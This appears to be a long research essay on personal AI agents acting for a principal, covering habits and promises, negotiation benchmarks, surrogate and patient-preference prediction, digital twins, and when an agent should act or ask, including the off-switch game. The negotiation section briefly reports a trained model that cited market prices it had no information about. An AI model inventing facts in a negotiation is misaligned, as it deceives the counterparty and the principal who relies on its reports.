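A principal may be trying to break a habit. Suppose she orders takeout most nights but has told her agent that she wants to stop. If she asks for the usual at 8:00, the agent should order it, perhaps after a reminder if she has asked for reminders, because what she eats is her decision. But the agent should not order unprompted just because she has usually ordered by then. It can use the habit to predict what she will ask for without treating it as an instruction.

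Frankfurt's theory gives a reason for the agent not to go further and enforce her better intentions itself, for instance by hiding the restaurant from her. He writes, in a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, that a person exercises free will in "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions." He adds that someone who lacks this freedom may feel the lack on realizing that the two match only by luck. If an agent secretly blocks her takeout, she eats the way she wants to eat, but not through anything she has done. Asking the agent in advance to refuse late orders is different, because she makes the commitment and chooses how to enforce it. When she asks, she should also decide whether she can cancel the arrangement at 8:05 on an evening when she is hungry.

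An agent can also be too quick to conclude that its principal disowns a habit. Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt, suggests that a desire can be part of a person because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires, rather than because she freely adopted it. The principal may complain about working late and still have built her career, and much of her self-respect, around being the one who stays. One regretful remark is weak evidence against that. Her promise to Sam is better evidence, because she accepted a sacrifice to change what she does.

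A principal may come to regret a promise. Perhaps she promised to lend Sam her car for August and now wants it herself. Wanting the car might be reason enough to change a plan, but her promise excludes that sort of reason, and regretting the promise doesn't release her from it. The agent can help her ask Sam to let her off, or find him a rental that she pays for. If she insists on backing out, the agent should generally send the message she wants, because the promise binds her and the decision to break it is hers. But it should not give Sam a false excuse, such as that the car is in the shop.

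Norms can differ between work and family even with the same person. If Sam joined her company, he would still expect a call about dinner, but he would expect her to move a budget meeting by editing the calendar, and a call might alarm him. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, notes that each group a person belongs to has its own norms, though a few, such as truth telling, apply in all of them. She argues in her earlier book that people find the applicable norm by matching the situation to similar ones they remember. An agent that files each contact under "work" or "family" will sometimes apply the wrong norm to Sam, because the norm depends on the occasion as well as the person.

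Knowing what the principal thinks of a norm may not help the agent much. Bicchieri reports that many studies find no correlation between people's behavior and their personal beliefs about what is right, while their beliefs about what their group approves of predict behavior more reliably. A principal who finds the phone rule silly may well follow it anyway. Bicchieri also separates social norms, which people follow on condition that others do, from moral norms, which they treat as unconditional. The fact that others do the same is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but not for harming someone. An agent can be more formal with a boss than with a brother, but it has no similar reason to be more honest with one than the other.

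Facts about other people may be the hardest to classify. Suppose Sam has confided in an email to his sister that he is getting divorced, and her agent has read it. The divorce passes the relevance test because it makes this dinner matter more and may justify a stronger effort to move the call. But Sam didn't tell her colleagues, and they need to know only that she has a family commitment.

*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), which examines agents shared by several people in a virtual environment, separates two problems. An agent has to keep track of whose information is whose, and it has to limit its use of information that a person has not revealed in the shared conversation. An agent could attribute the divorce to the right person and still mention it to everyone. Even if the agent never mentions the divorce, using the information can reveal something, since colleagues who see her move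 an important call may guess that something is wrong. What the agent may pass on depends on norms of disclosure.

### When the other side wants the opposite

Sam and his sister want roughly the same thing on Thursday, so it helps to tell Sam that she can manage any time before 9:00. A seller, a landlord or an insurer often wants the opposite of what the principal wants, and this aspect of the relationship also changes the best action. If the agent tells a seller that she can pay up to $900, that will probably cost her money.

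*SocialReasoning-Bench*, which Microsoft Research released in May 2026, tests whether agents can represent a principal in such relationships. In its calendar tasks, an agent manages the principal's day and answers a meeting request from another agent. It receives a value from 0 to 1 for how much the principal likes each time slot. The other side has the inverse values, so the best slot for one is the worst for the other. At least three slots are free on both calendars, and the opening request always clashes with something on the principal's. In the marketplace tasks, the agent buys a single product. The principal has a private maximum price, the seller has a lower private minimum, and the seller opens above the principal's maximum.

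The main score, outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the agent secures. For a purchase, it is the buyer's maximum minus the price paid, divided by the gap between the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum. If the buyer would pay $100 and the seller would accept $60, a deal at $90 scores (100 − 90) / (100 − 60) = 0.25.

An agent can score well by luck if the other side makes a good offer, so the researchers also measure due diligence, which is how often the agent's decisions match those of a fixed "reasonable agent" policy. This policy gathers information first, opens with a favorable proposal and concedes only after better options run out.

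The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each against a separate copy of Gemini 3 Flash, for at most ten rounds. One prompt described only the agent's role and tools, while the other also told the agent to consult every source and push for the best possible outcome.

Nearly every task ended in a meeting or a sale, but often on poor terms. In the marketplace, all four models had outcome scores at or near zero, meaning they paid close to the highest price their principal would accept. GPT-4.1 showed poor diligence and got a poor outcome in 95% of marketplace tasks. The other three were diligent but still got poor outcomes in roughly 90%. A more demanding prompt raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the marketplace, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

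The calendar results are better, though hard to reconcile. Microsoft Research reports that the models averaged below the midpoint, but also that Gemini 3 Flash combined a good outcome with good diligence in 90% of tasks, where "good" means at least 0.5. Both can be true of Gemini only if those good outcomes averaged less than about 0.56. Different prompts may explain the discrepancy, but the researchers don't state which prompt produced which figure.

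Every agent received its principal's preferences in full, so missing preferences can't explain the weak calendar scores. The agents seem to have had trouble with the relationship itself, especially with resisting someone who gains what the principal loses. They did worse when the other side in a calendar task was deliberately manipulative, and all except Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with it. Agents refused more often in the marketplace, perhaps because bad intentions are harder to spot in a friendly request to meet.

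A follow-up suggests that training can correct much of this. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on adapted versions of both tasks and on four other negotiation games. Before training, the model disclosed its maximum price or budget to the seller in 62% of its opening marketplace messages, and its average opening offer was 96% of that maximum. Training almost eliminated the disclosures and cut the average opening offer to 36% of the maximum. The model's marketplace score rose from 0.174 to 0.838, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.985 without this training.

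These scores are not comparable with those from May. GPT-4.1 scored close to zero in the original marketplace and 0.804 in the adapted one, so changes to the test evidently make a very large difference. The near-zero scores do not establish a fixed limit on what even that older model could do.

Hua and colleagues also examined which kind of knowledge about the other side helps. Among their trained models, those that predicted the other side's next move more accurately tended to negotiate better results, while accuracy in inferring the other side's preferences had little relationship to results. An agent that knows what a seller wants may still not know whether the seller will walk away from an offer of $70.

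An agent can give away more than price. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 10,298 cases in which the other side could exploit what an agent discloses or manipulate its decisions. The cases include bargaining, seeking redress, dealing with gatekeepers and taking financial advice.

Tough bargaining has drawbacks when the relationship matters. In Hua and colleagues' calendar tasks, a version of the small model without calendar training booked a meeting in 92% of games but got its principal nothing of value in 63%. After calendar training, it booked a meeting in only 74%, and the share with no value fell to 35%. That tradeoff is good with a pushy stranger but would be bad with Sam, because the principal promised not to let the dinner fall through. The trained model also became somewhat dishonest. In one price game, it cited market prices it had no information about.

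Microsoft Research acknowledges that its benchmark's scores treat every counterparty alike, and gives the example of an agent that damages a valuable relationship by pushing a senior executive too hard over a meeting time. Each task is also a single encounter, so the agent has no reputation to protect. Because the two sides' calendar values are inverses, an agent earns a perfect score only by getting the slot that suits the other person least. The benchmark's documentation, *Running benchmarks*, lists optional instructions on privacy, checking information, persistence and maximizing the outcome, but none describes the other person's relationship to the principal.

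### A separate model for each relationship

An agent may need more than one model of the person it serves if the same behavior can be loyal when dealing with a seller and rude when dealing with a brother. In *Combodied Agents*, a proposal for agents that support a person over time, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue against keeping a single undifferentiated model. A person can be a parent, a patient, an employee or a customer, and each role has its own norms, obligations, vulnerabilities and permissions. They want the agent's memory and its rights to intervene to depend on the relationship. They also call a single global memory unsafe, because information about family history or health problems could carry over into an unrelated setting such as work.

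The safety argument is persuasive, because an agent that has no access to information about Sam's divorce when it writes to colleagues can't mention it by mistake. But Ding and colleagues offer no experiment showing that separate models lead to better decisions.

*Words or Deeds?* (2026) examines how language models predict users' decisions in games with AI agents. How often users cooperated, and how often they did what they said they would, varied with the agent's persona. The paper concludes that a platform should calibrate its predictions for each persona, since a user "who keeps agreements with one agent may not with another." Giving the predicting model users' personality scores reduced one bias in its forecasts by only about a quarter, so a richer general description of the user was not an adequate substitute for that calibration. However, these games were against software, and people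 may be more or less consistent with their families and colleagues.

Modeling each relationship separately leaves less data for each model. Suppose a principal has a record of 60 dinners, divided evenly among six relationships, and cancels half of them. An estimate of her cancellation rate from all 60 dinners has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 16 for an estimate from the 10 dinners in one relationship. The relationships that matter most may also provide the least data, as with a brother who visits once a year.

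Separate models can also hide the conflicts an agent most needs to see. If Thursday's call is recorded only in the work model and the promised dinner only in the family model, an agent using either one would keep one commitment without seeing that it conflicts with the other. Some facts, such as a shellfish allergy, belong in every model, and if she corrects one of them, the agent has to update every copy. The agent must also decide which model to use for Sam if he is both her brother and her colleague.

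A compromise is to start from the principal's general pattern and adjust it for each relationship as evidence builds up. Statisticians do this by taking a weighted average of the overall rate and the rate within one group. The group's own rate gets a weight of n / (n + k), where n is the number of observations in the group and k is the number needed for the two rates to count equally. Suppose the principal has canceled 60% of all dinners when work ran late, but only one of four with Sam. If k is 16, Sam's own rate of 25% gets a weight of 4/20, and the estimate for him is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 60% = 53%.

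This averaging suits habits, but not commitments. Her promise to Sam is a single event, so it has no rate, and she made it only to him. The agent should not treat it as weaker because of her record with other people, or apply it to them. Even if the 53% estimate is right, it is only a forecast that she might break her word, and it gives the agent no reason to break it for her.

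## How accurately people and models predict someone else's choices

The 53% estimate of how likely the principal was to cancel on Sam used invented numbers. Researchers have measured how accurately people predict each other's choices, mostly in medicine, where relatives decide for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. A spouse of thirty years knows things about a patient that an agent couldn't learn from a calendar, so relatives' accuracy gives some idea of how hard the task is for an agent.

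### Two standards for deciding on someone's behalf

A surrogate is someone who makes decisions for an incapacitated patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two legal standards for surrogates. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to work out what the patient would have wanted in the circumstances if able to decide. Under best interests, the surrogate chooses what would be good for the patient, which courts have usually taken to mean what a reasonable person would want, such as comfort and freedom from pain. Substituted judgment is based on respect for autonomy, and best interests is based on beneficence.

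On the orthodox view, a surrogate should follow the instructions the patient left in an advance directive, if there is one. Otherwise the surrogate should use substituted judgment, and decide by the patient's best interests only when too little is known about the patient's wishes and values.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into a counterfactual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (the surrogate ought to decide the same way). Studies of accuracy address only the counterfactual question, so someone could predict a patient's choice perfectly and still doubt that the surrogate ought to follow it.

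The two standards can conflict. The encyclopedia describes a woman who values her intellect and does not want her life prolonged if she develops dementia. She later develops it, forgets why she minded, and enjoys gardening and music. Ronald Dworkin held that her earlier wishes should govern, because she can no longer act from conviction. Agnieszka Jaworska replied that a person who still values things, such as her family, has interests that count even if she can't work out how to act on them. Unlike this patient, an agent's principal can usually settle a conflict between her old instructions and her present wishes herself.

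Not all surrogates accept the orthodox ranking, which puts what the patient would have chosen ahead of the patient's best interests. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed said they would not use a tool that predicts the patient's choice because they decided by best interests. So when a relative's decision differs from what the patient would have chosen, the relative didn't necessarily predict wrongly.

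### How often relatives are right

The standard figure for how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices is 68%. It comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), which pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 hypothetical scenarios and 19,526 paired answers.

A follow-up article, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, explains the method. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation in each hypothetical scenario, and separately asked the surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. More than 90% of the scenarios involved life-sustaining treatment. The method tests predictions of what people say they would want, because nobody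 can ask a patient who is in a coma.

A newer review found similar accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) covered 34 articles, 26 of which measured how well surrogates knew the wishes of people who had dementia or were asked to imagine having it. The median agreement was 71%, and the middle half of the results fell between 64% and 75%. The review includes articles from as far back as the 1990s, so it isn't a fully independent check on the 2006 figure.

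Clayton and colleagues' summaries of the individual studies suggest where surrogates go wrong. In a study of 60 pairs, surrogates were right about treatment 51% of the time for the patient's current state of health, but only 36% of the time for a severe stroke with coma and 30% for cancer. In another, with 267 pairs, surrogates generally knew which values mattered to the patient but underestimated the importance of 16 of 24 values. A third found more errors when the surrogate and patient rated the quality of life in a given condition differently. That fits a suggestion in *Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision Making* that people may decide for others with a distorted version of the process they use for themselves.

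Agreement rates can also overstate how well someone predicts when most people make the same choice. A study of decisions about strokes, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. The surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so answering yes for every patient would have been more accurate.

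Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often the two sets of answers would match if they were unrelated. Patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a question about joining a certain kind of clinical trial, on which patients were more divided, kappa was −0.02, no better than chance.

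### Whether talking beforehand helps

Shalowitz and colleagues found that neither discussing preferences with the patient beforehand nor being chosen by the patient made surrogates more accurate. Later results are mixed. Clayton and colleagues cite a survey of 2,750 couples in which discussion was associated with less uncertainty among surrogates but not with fewer errors. A randomized trial by Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022), *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, found no statistically significant gain in accuracy.

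A more structured conversation did better. *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* (Song, Manatunga and colleagues, 2024) randomized dialysis clinics with 426 patient–surrogate pairs. In the intervention clinics, a trained health worker led each pair through a session (median length one hour) on how the patient understood the illness and what they wanted from care. Two weeks later, 61.0% of those pairs gave matching, definite answers to both scenarios they were asked about, compared with 50.3% of pairs in the other clinics.

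That is a real improvement, but after an hour of guided talk, almost four in ten pairs still disagreed. The session also made patients slightly less conflicted about their own choices, so some of the gain may have come from patients making up their minds rather than surrogates learning what patients already wanted. Agreement also rose in the comparison group, from 39.0%, perhaps because answering the questions led people to talk.

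Picturing the same situation may matter as much as discussing it. Clayton and colleagues report a tiny experiment, with 14 pairs, in which every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. Talking about dementia won't help much if one person takes it to mean forgetting names and the other takes it to mean being bedridden. A principal and an agent can also understand a phrase like "somewhere nice" differently.

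Patients also change their minds. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Studies with more interviews found more changes, partly because each extra interview is another chance to record one. Patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis all contributed to these changes. Some of a surrogate's errors may therefore come from accurately remembering what the patient used to want.

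### Patient preference predictors

If relatives are wrong a third of the time, software might do as well or better. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use a survey of a large population about hypothetical treatments to estimate what a patient of a given age, sex, religion and so on would most likely want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) lists three roles Rid and Wendler had in mind for it. It could inform the discussion, set a weak default that holds unless the surrogate objects, or set a strong default that gives way only to compelling evidence about the patient's values.

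Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first patient preference predictor that uses machine learning. With data on 1,811 people in Switzerland, they predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, one on data that a hospital would probably hold, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three, even the demographic model, were more accurate than the person's own partner, and accuracy reached 70.6%. The study tested only one question, and 70.6% is a modest accuracy.

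In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the demographic statistics with the patient's own words. They would further train an existing language model on the patient's emails, posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. Families and doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would want, how the patient would want others to decide, and how sure the patient would be. Their example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about tube feeding. A demographic predictor might report that most women like her would refuse it, while her own writing might suggest that she would accept.

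Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a model fine-tuned on a patient's writing is unnecessary if she wrote about the treatment in question and unhelpful if she didn't. If she once wrote to a friend about tube feeding, her family should read the message itself, with its date and context, because fine-tuning loses details such as whether she was joking. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model's answer comes from patterns in its general training text but still sounds like her. Marchegiani proposes software that finds the patient's own statements and shows them word for word.

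This seems right about the two extremes. In between, a person may leave thousands of clues about their views on risk, dependence and faith, none decisive on its own and too many for a family to read in time. A model that combined them well would be useful. Simulations of living people are the best test so far of whether models can do this.

### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Even a predictor that was always right might fail to respect the patient's autonomy. Some critics of the demographic version say a decision should rest only on reasons the patient would have used, and few people refuse a ventilator because of their age bracket. The personalized version largely avoids this objection when it can learn from relevant writing by the patient.

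Another objection is that a machine can't appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that this objection would also apply to many human surrogates. Nobody says a son fails to respect his mother if he correctly reports what she told him last month but never understood why she felt that way. A third objection, which Mainz raised against the demographic version, is that people may care how others predict their choices, and might not want anyone to use their social media posts, for example. Earp and colleagues would address this by making the tool voluntary and letting people exclude sources.

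The objection that most concerns agents is that a prediction of someone's choice is not a choice that person has made. This also applied to the earlier example of the agent with perfect forecasts about dinner. Funer and Hempeler take the objection from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that a competent person's choice is "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference." By writing a directive, a patient makes a decision as well as giving good evidence of what they want.

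Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy takes more than satisfying preferences. Their 2026 reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defends the predictor as a supplement for surrogates when the patient can't be consulted and has left no clear instructions. That argument works for a patient in a coma, where the alternative is a relative's guess, but it gives much less support to an agent whose principal is in a meeting and can be asked afterwards.

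In the 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues also argue that a predictor should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would refuse it. For example, a patient with a morbid fear of needles might refuse an intravenous drug that fits those values. This is the same distinction as the one between endorsed and unendorsed habits. It makes the predictor harder to test. Researchers can compare its predictions with what people say they would choose, but if it is supposed to depart from those answers when they come from fear or weakness of will, a mismatch could mean either that it made an error or that it worked as intended.

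### Learning assistants before language models

Software that learns one person's choices dates back to at least 1994, when Tom Mitchell and colleagues described the Calendar Apprentice, a program that suggested the length, place, day and time of each new meeting. The user accepted each suggestion or typed over it, and the program trained on both responses. Each night it learned new rules from recent entries, for example that meetings with a certain group last an hour. Over about five user-years it learned several thousand rules.

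Pattie Maes's "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload," from the same year, described agents for email, scheduling and news. The agents stored what the user did in each situation and, when a new message came in, looked for the most similar earlier situations. The user set two confidence thresholds, a higher one for acting and a lower one for making a suggestion.

These programs had an advantage over the medical predictors because they predicted choices that the user made every week and got immediate feedback when they were wrong. The choices were also narrow in range. The Calendar Apprentice could propose an hour for a meeting but could not represent a promise to Sam.

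### Simulations of named people

A language model can try to predict a person's answer to any question. In the best-known test, first reported in 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered surveys and played economic games as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

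The results are usually quoted as normalized accuracy, which is the share of a person's answers that the simulation matched, divided by the share that the person matched on the second occasion. A score of 1.0 means the simulation agreed with the person as often as the person did two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the main figures:

| What the model knew | What it predicted | Normalized accuracy |
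|---|---|---|
| Interview and survey answers | General Social Survey | 0.86 |
| Interview | General Social Survey | 0.83 |
| Demographics only | General Social Survey | 0.74 |
| Personal data from the study | Big Five personality inventory | 0.80 |
| Personal data from the study | Economic games | 0.66 |

The normalized score of 0.86 is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, the simulation matched 69% of their answers (0.86 × 0.80), not 86%. Dividing by consistency also raises the score for guessing. At the same 80% consistency, coin flips on yes-or-no questions score 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.63.

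A model can also predict a person's choices more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone picks at random, choosing the Thai restaurant 80% of the time and the Italian one otherwise. Two of her choices will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a forecast of "Thai" is right 80% of the time, for a normalized score of 0.80/0.68, or 1.18. Normalizing is a fair way to avoid penalizing a model for people's inconsistency, but it doesn't measure how much the model knows about the individual. The demographic row is more useful for that, because comparing against it shows that two hours of interview raised the score from 0.74 to 0.83.

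Toubia and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built "digital twins" of 2,058 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. Across 17 tasks, the twins matched 71.72% of people's answers, about 88% of the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again (81.72%). More than a dozen variations in format, model and prompting gave similar results. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects tested.

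*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Twins built from full personal data scored 0.748 for accuracy, twins built from demographics alone scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The measure gives partial credit for near misses, which makes high scores easy to get. If true answers were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always answering 0 would score 0.5, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.75, so a twin could match these results without using any information about the person.

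Correlation can reveal this because it measures whether the twins of cautious people are more cautious than the twins of bold ones. The full data did improve this correlation, though it was still modest and the twins differed from one another less than the people did. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes item-level correlation, which compares people on one question, from participant-profile correlation, which compares one person's answers across many questions. A personal agent needs something like the second, because it must know whether its principal cares more about punctuality or price, rather than where she ranks among strangers. But a twin can score well on participant-profile correlation just by reproducing preferences that nearly everyone shares. The study also checks whether errors depend on the true answer, as they would if a twin guessed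 too high for people at the bottom of a scale and too low for those at the top.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) tested whether models could predict personality questionnaires from a person's writing, and concluded that low average error doesn't show that a model can predict individuals. Many of the models gave roughly the predictions they would have given for anyone. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, and only for some traits. Both GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, which Toubia and colleagues used for their main results, are now old, so current models may well extract more from the same data. The most important comparison would still be with predictions based on demographics.

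### What a delegated agent can take from these figures

This evidence gives limited support to the idea that personalized predictors can use faint clues about a person. Models do learn something about individuals from interviews and questionnaires, but most of their accuracy comes from what people have in common, which is where an agent needs the least help. An agent needs a personal forecast for choices on which sensible people differ, such as Thursday's dinner, and the forecast will probably be less accurate for those choices than it is on average.

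Predicting survey answers is also easier than acting for someone, because a survey supplies the options and an agent has to think of them. Mistakes matter more too, since a wrong message reaches Sam, while a wrong answer in a simulated survey affects nobody. The economic games are the closest of Park's tests to action, and the score there was 0.66. Errors also add up within a task. If an agent had to guess whether to postpone, what time to propose, what to say about the call and whether to phone or text, and had an independent 72% chance of getting each right, it would get all four right only 27% of the time.

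An agent may well do better at predicting routine choices. Hardly anyone has a record of past decisions about ventilators, but a principal may have moved two hundred meetings, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* cites evidence that training on people's past behavior can improve predictions of what they do next. An agent can also learn from corrections, as the Calendar Apprentice did. It could easily exceed 70% accuracy in predicting the meeting lengths a principal would choose, yet be much less accurate in predicting whether they would tell a brother that work came first.

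An agent's average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular prediction is right. Suppose one agent predicts 80 of 100 decisions correctly but has no idea which 20 it got wrong. Another predicts only 70 correctly, but it doubts 40 of its predictions, including 25 of the 30 wrong ones. If it checks those 40 with its principal, it makes 5 mistakes instead of the first agent's 20, but it interrupts its principal 40 times.

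## When an agent knows enough to act without asking

An agent that checks with its principal makes 5 mistakes instead of 20 but interrupts her 40 times. Whether she is better off depends on how much a mistake bothers her compared with an interruption. If one mistake bothers her as much as 20 interruptions, never checking is as bad for her as 400 interruptions (20 × 20), while checking is as bad as 140 (5 × 20 + 40). But if she can undo a mistake with no more trouble than two interruptions, the totals are 40 and 50, and she is slightly better off with the agent that never checks.

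An agent can make the same comparison before each action, provided it has permission to take that action.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the principal wants a certain action. The action gives her a benefit B if she wants it and a loss L if she doesn't. She loses c in time and attention if the agent asks first. Assume for now that she always answers immediately and truthfully. Doing nothing has a value of zero.

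| Option | Expected value to the principal |
|---|---|
| Act | pB − (1 − p)L |
| Ask, then act only if she says yes | pB − c |
| Do nothing | 0 |

Acting is better than asking when (1 − p)L < c, or equivalently when p > 1 − c/L. With c = 1 and L = 20, p has to be above 0.95. If the agent can undo the action, which lowers L to 2, p only has to be above 0.5. The models in DelegationBench also acted less often when nobody could undo the result.

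A large benefit B is no reason to act without asking, because the principal gets the same benefit whether the agent acts now or after she says yes. B matters only when the agent is choosing between asking and doing nothing. Asking is better when p > c/B, or p > 0.1 if B is 10.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to c, which makes it easier to set. Few people could say in numbers how bad a wrong message to Sam would be, but the principal may be able to say how many needless questions she would accept to prevent one. If she says 20, the threshold is 0.95.

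One confidence threshold therefore can't suit every task. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which the model estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its final choice, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. One test mixed a game of guessing animals, where a right answer earned 1 point, with medical diagnosis, where it earned 10. The others involved recommending flights and shopping online. Without any tuning, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the test that mixed animals and diagnosis, it scored 14.14 when the burden of asking was very low, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed threshold.

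### What a personal fact is worth

In the Thursday dinner example, the action is asking Sam to start at 8:00, with B = 10, L = 20 and c = 1. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the principal wants this. If it acts without checking with her, her expected loss from a mistake is 0.1 × 20 = 2. That is more than the 1 she loses by being asked, so the agent should check with her first.

Now suppose the agent can find out whether she and Sam have tickets for a show afterward. Nine times in ten they don't, and p rises to 0.98. If they do, p falls to 0.18. These figures have to average to the original 0.9 (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18), because an agent that expected to become more confident after checking should already be more confident.

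| What the agent finds | How often | New p | Best choice | Average cost of error and asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tickets | 90% | 0.98 | Act | 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 |
| Tickets | 10% | 0.18 | Ask | 1.00 |

Knowing about the tickets lowers the average cost per occasion from 1 to 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.46, a saving of 0.54.

Learning a fact doesn't help if the agent would make the same choice whatever it turned out to be. If the answer could only move p to 0.94 or 0.54, the agent would ask her either way. Facts also help less when mistakes do little harm. With L = 2, the agent would act at p = 0.9 without looking anything up, with an average loss of 0.2. Knowing about the tickets would lower that loss by only 0.064, to 0.136. A developer deciding which facts an agent should collect could therefore start with the actions hardest to undo.

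The principal has to weigh what a fact saves against the burden of collecting it. Asking her about the tickets would be a burden of 1, more than the 0.54 it saves, so the agent might as well ask about the dinner itself. Searching her mail takes none of her attention but reduces her privacy. Asking about a more lasting fact, such as how late Sam is willing to eat, can be worthwhile after two dinners if the answer also saves 0.54 each time.

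### Acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Thresholds on this estimate determined whether LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

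Horvitz assigns a utility to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the action, and the program should choose the option whose line is highest at the current probability. Doing nothing is typically best at low probabilities, asking in the middle and acting at high ones. With the dinner numbers, the agent should do nothing below 0.1, ask between 0.1 and 0.95, and act above 0.95.

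The middle range, where the agent should ask, shrinks as questions become more burdensome. If c rises from 1 to 3 because the principal is having a bad day, the agent should ask only if p is between 0.3 and 0.85. Once c exceeds about 6.7, it should never ask. It should act if p is above two thirds and otherwise leave the dinner as it is.

Horvitz's thresholds also change with the user's situation. When the user is concentrating on other work, an unwanted service is worse, so the threshold for acting rises. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to provide a service they want is then worse. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

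An agent can sometimes reduce c by waiting. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before opening the calendar themselves and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a limit. LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites later experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their task. It is probably better to ask about Thursday's dinner between two meetings than during one, as long as the gap comes before 7:00.

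Horvitz also recommends "doing less" when the program is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the most relevant week instead of guessing. An agent that can't choose between 8:00 and 8:30 could still check which times the restaurant has free.

### Assistance games

The same reasoning appears in work on assistance games, in which a person and a machine both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but the machine starts out uncertain what those are. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a simple case in which a robot can act immediately, propose the action and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. If the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is better if the robot is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad.

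For an action with only two possible outcomes, their formula gives the advantage of waiting as the smaller of pB and (1 − p)L. For the dinner, these are 9 and 2, so the advantage is 2. The game assigns no cost to waiting, so subtracting a cost of 1 for the question leaves a net advantage of 1 for asking. The advantage of waiting exceeds c only when p is between the two thresholds, c/B and 1 − c/L.

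The advantage disappears as the robot becomes certain, and it can become a disadvantage if the human chooses badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not let the toddler switch it off. Competent adults make mistakes too, especially when they answer in a hurry. If the principal gives the wrong answer one time in twenty, the threshold for acting on the dinner without asking falls from 0.95 to about 0.92, because asking no longer removes all the risk.

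They also point out in a footnote that a robot could know a person's preferences exactly and still choose disastrously if it lacked a key fact the person has. A personal agent may know that its principal puts family before work but not know that Sam is her brother.

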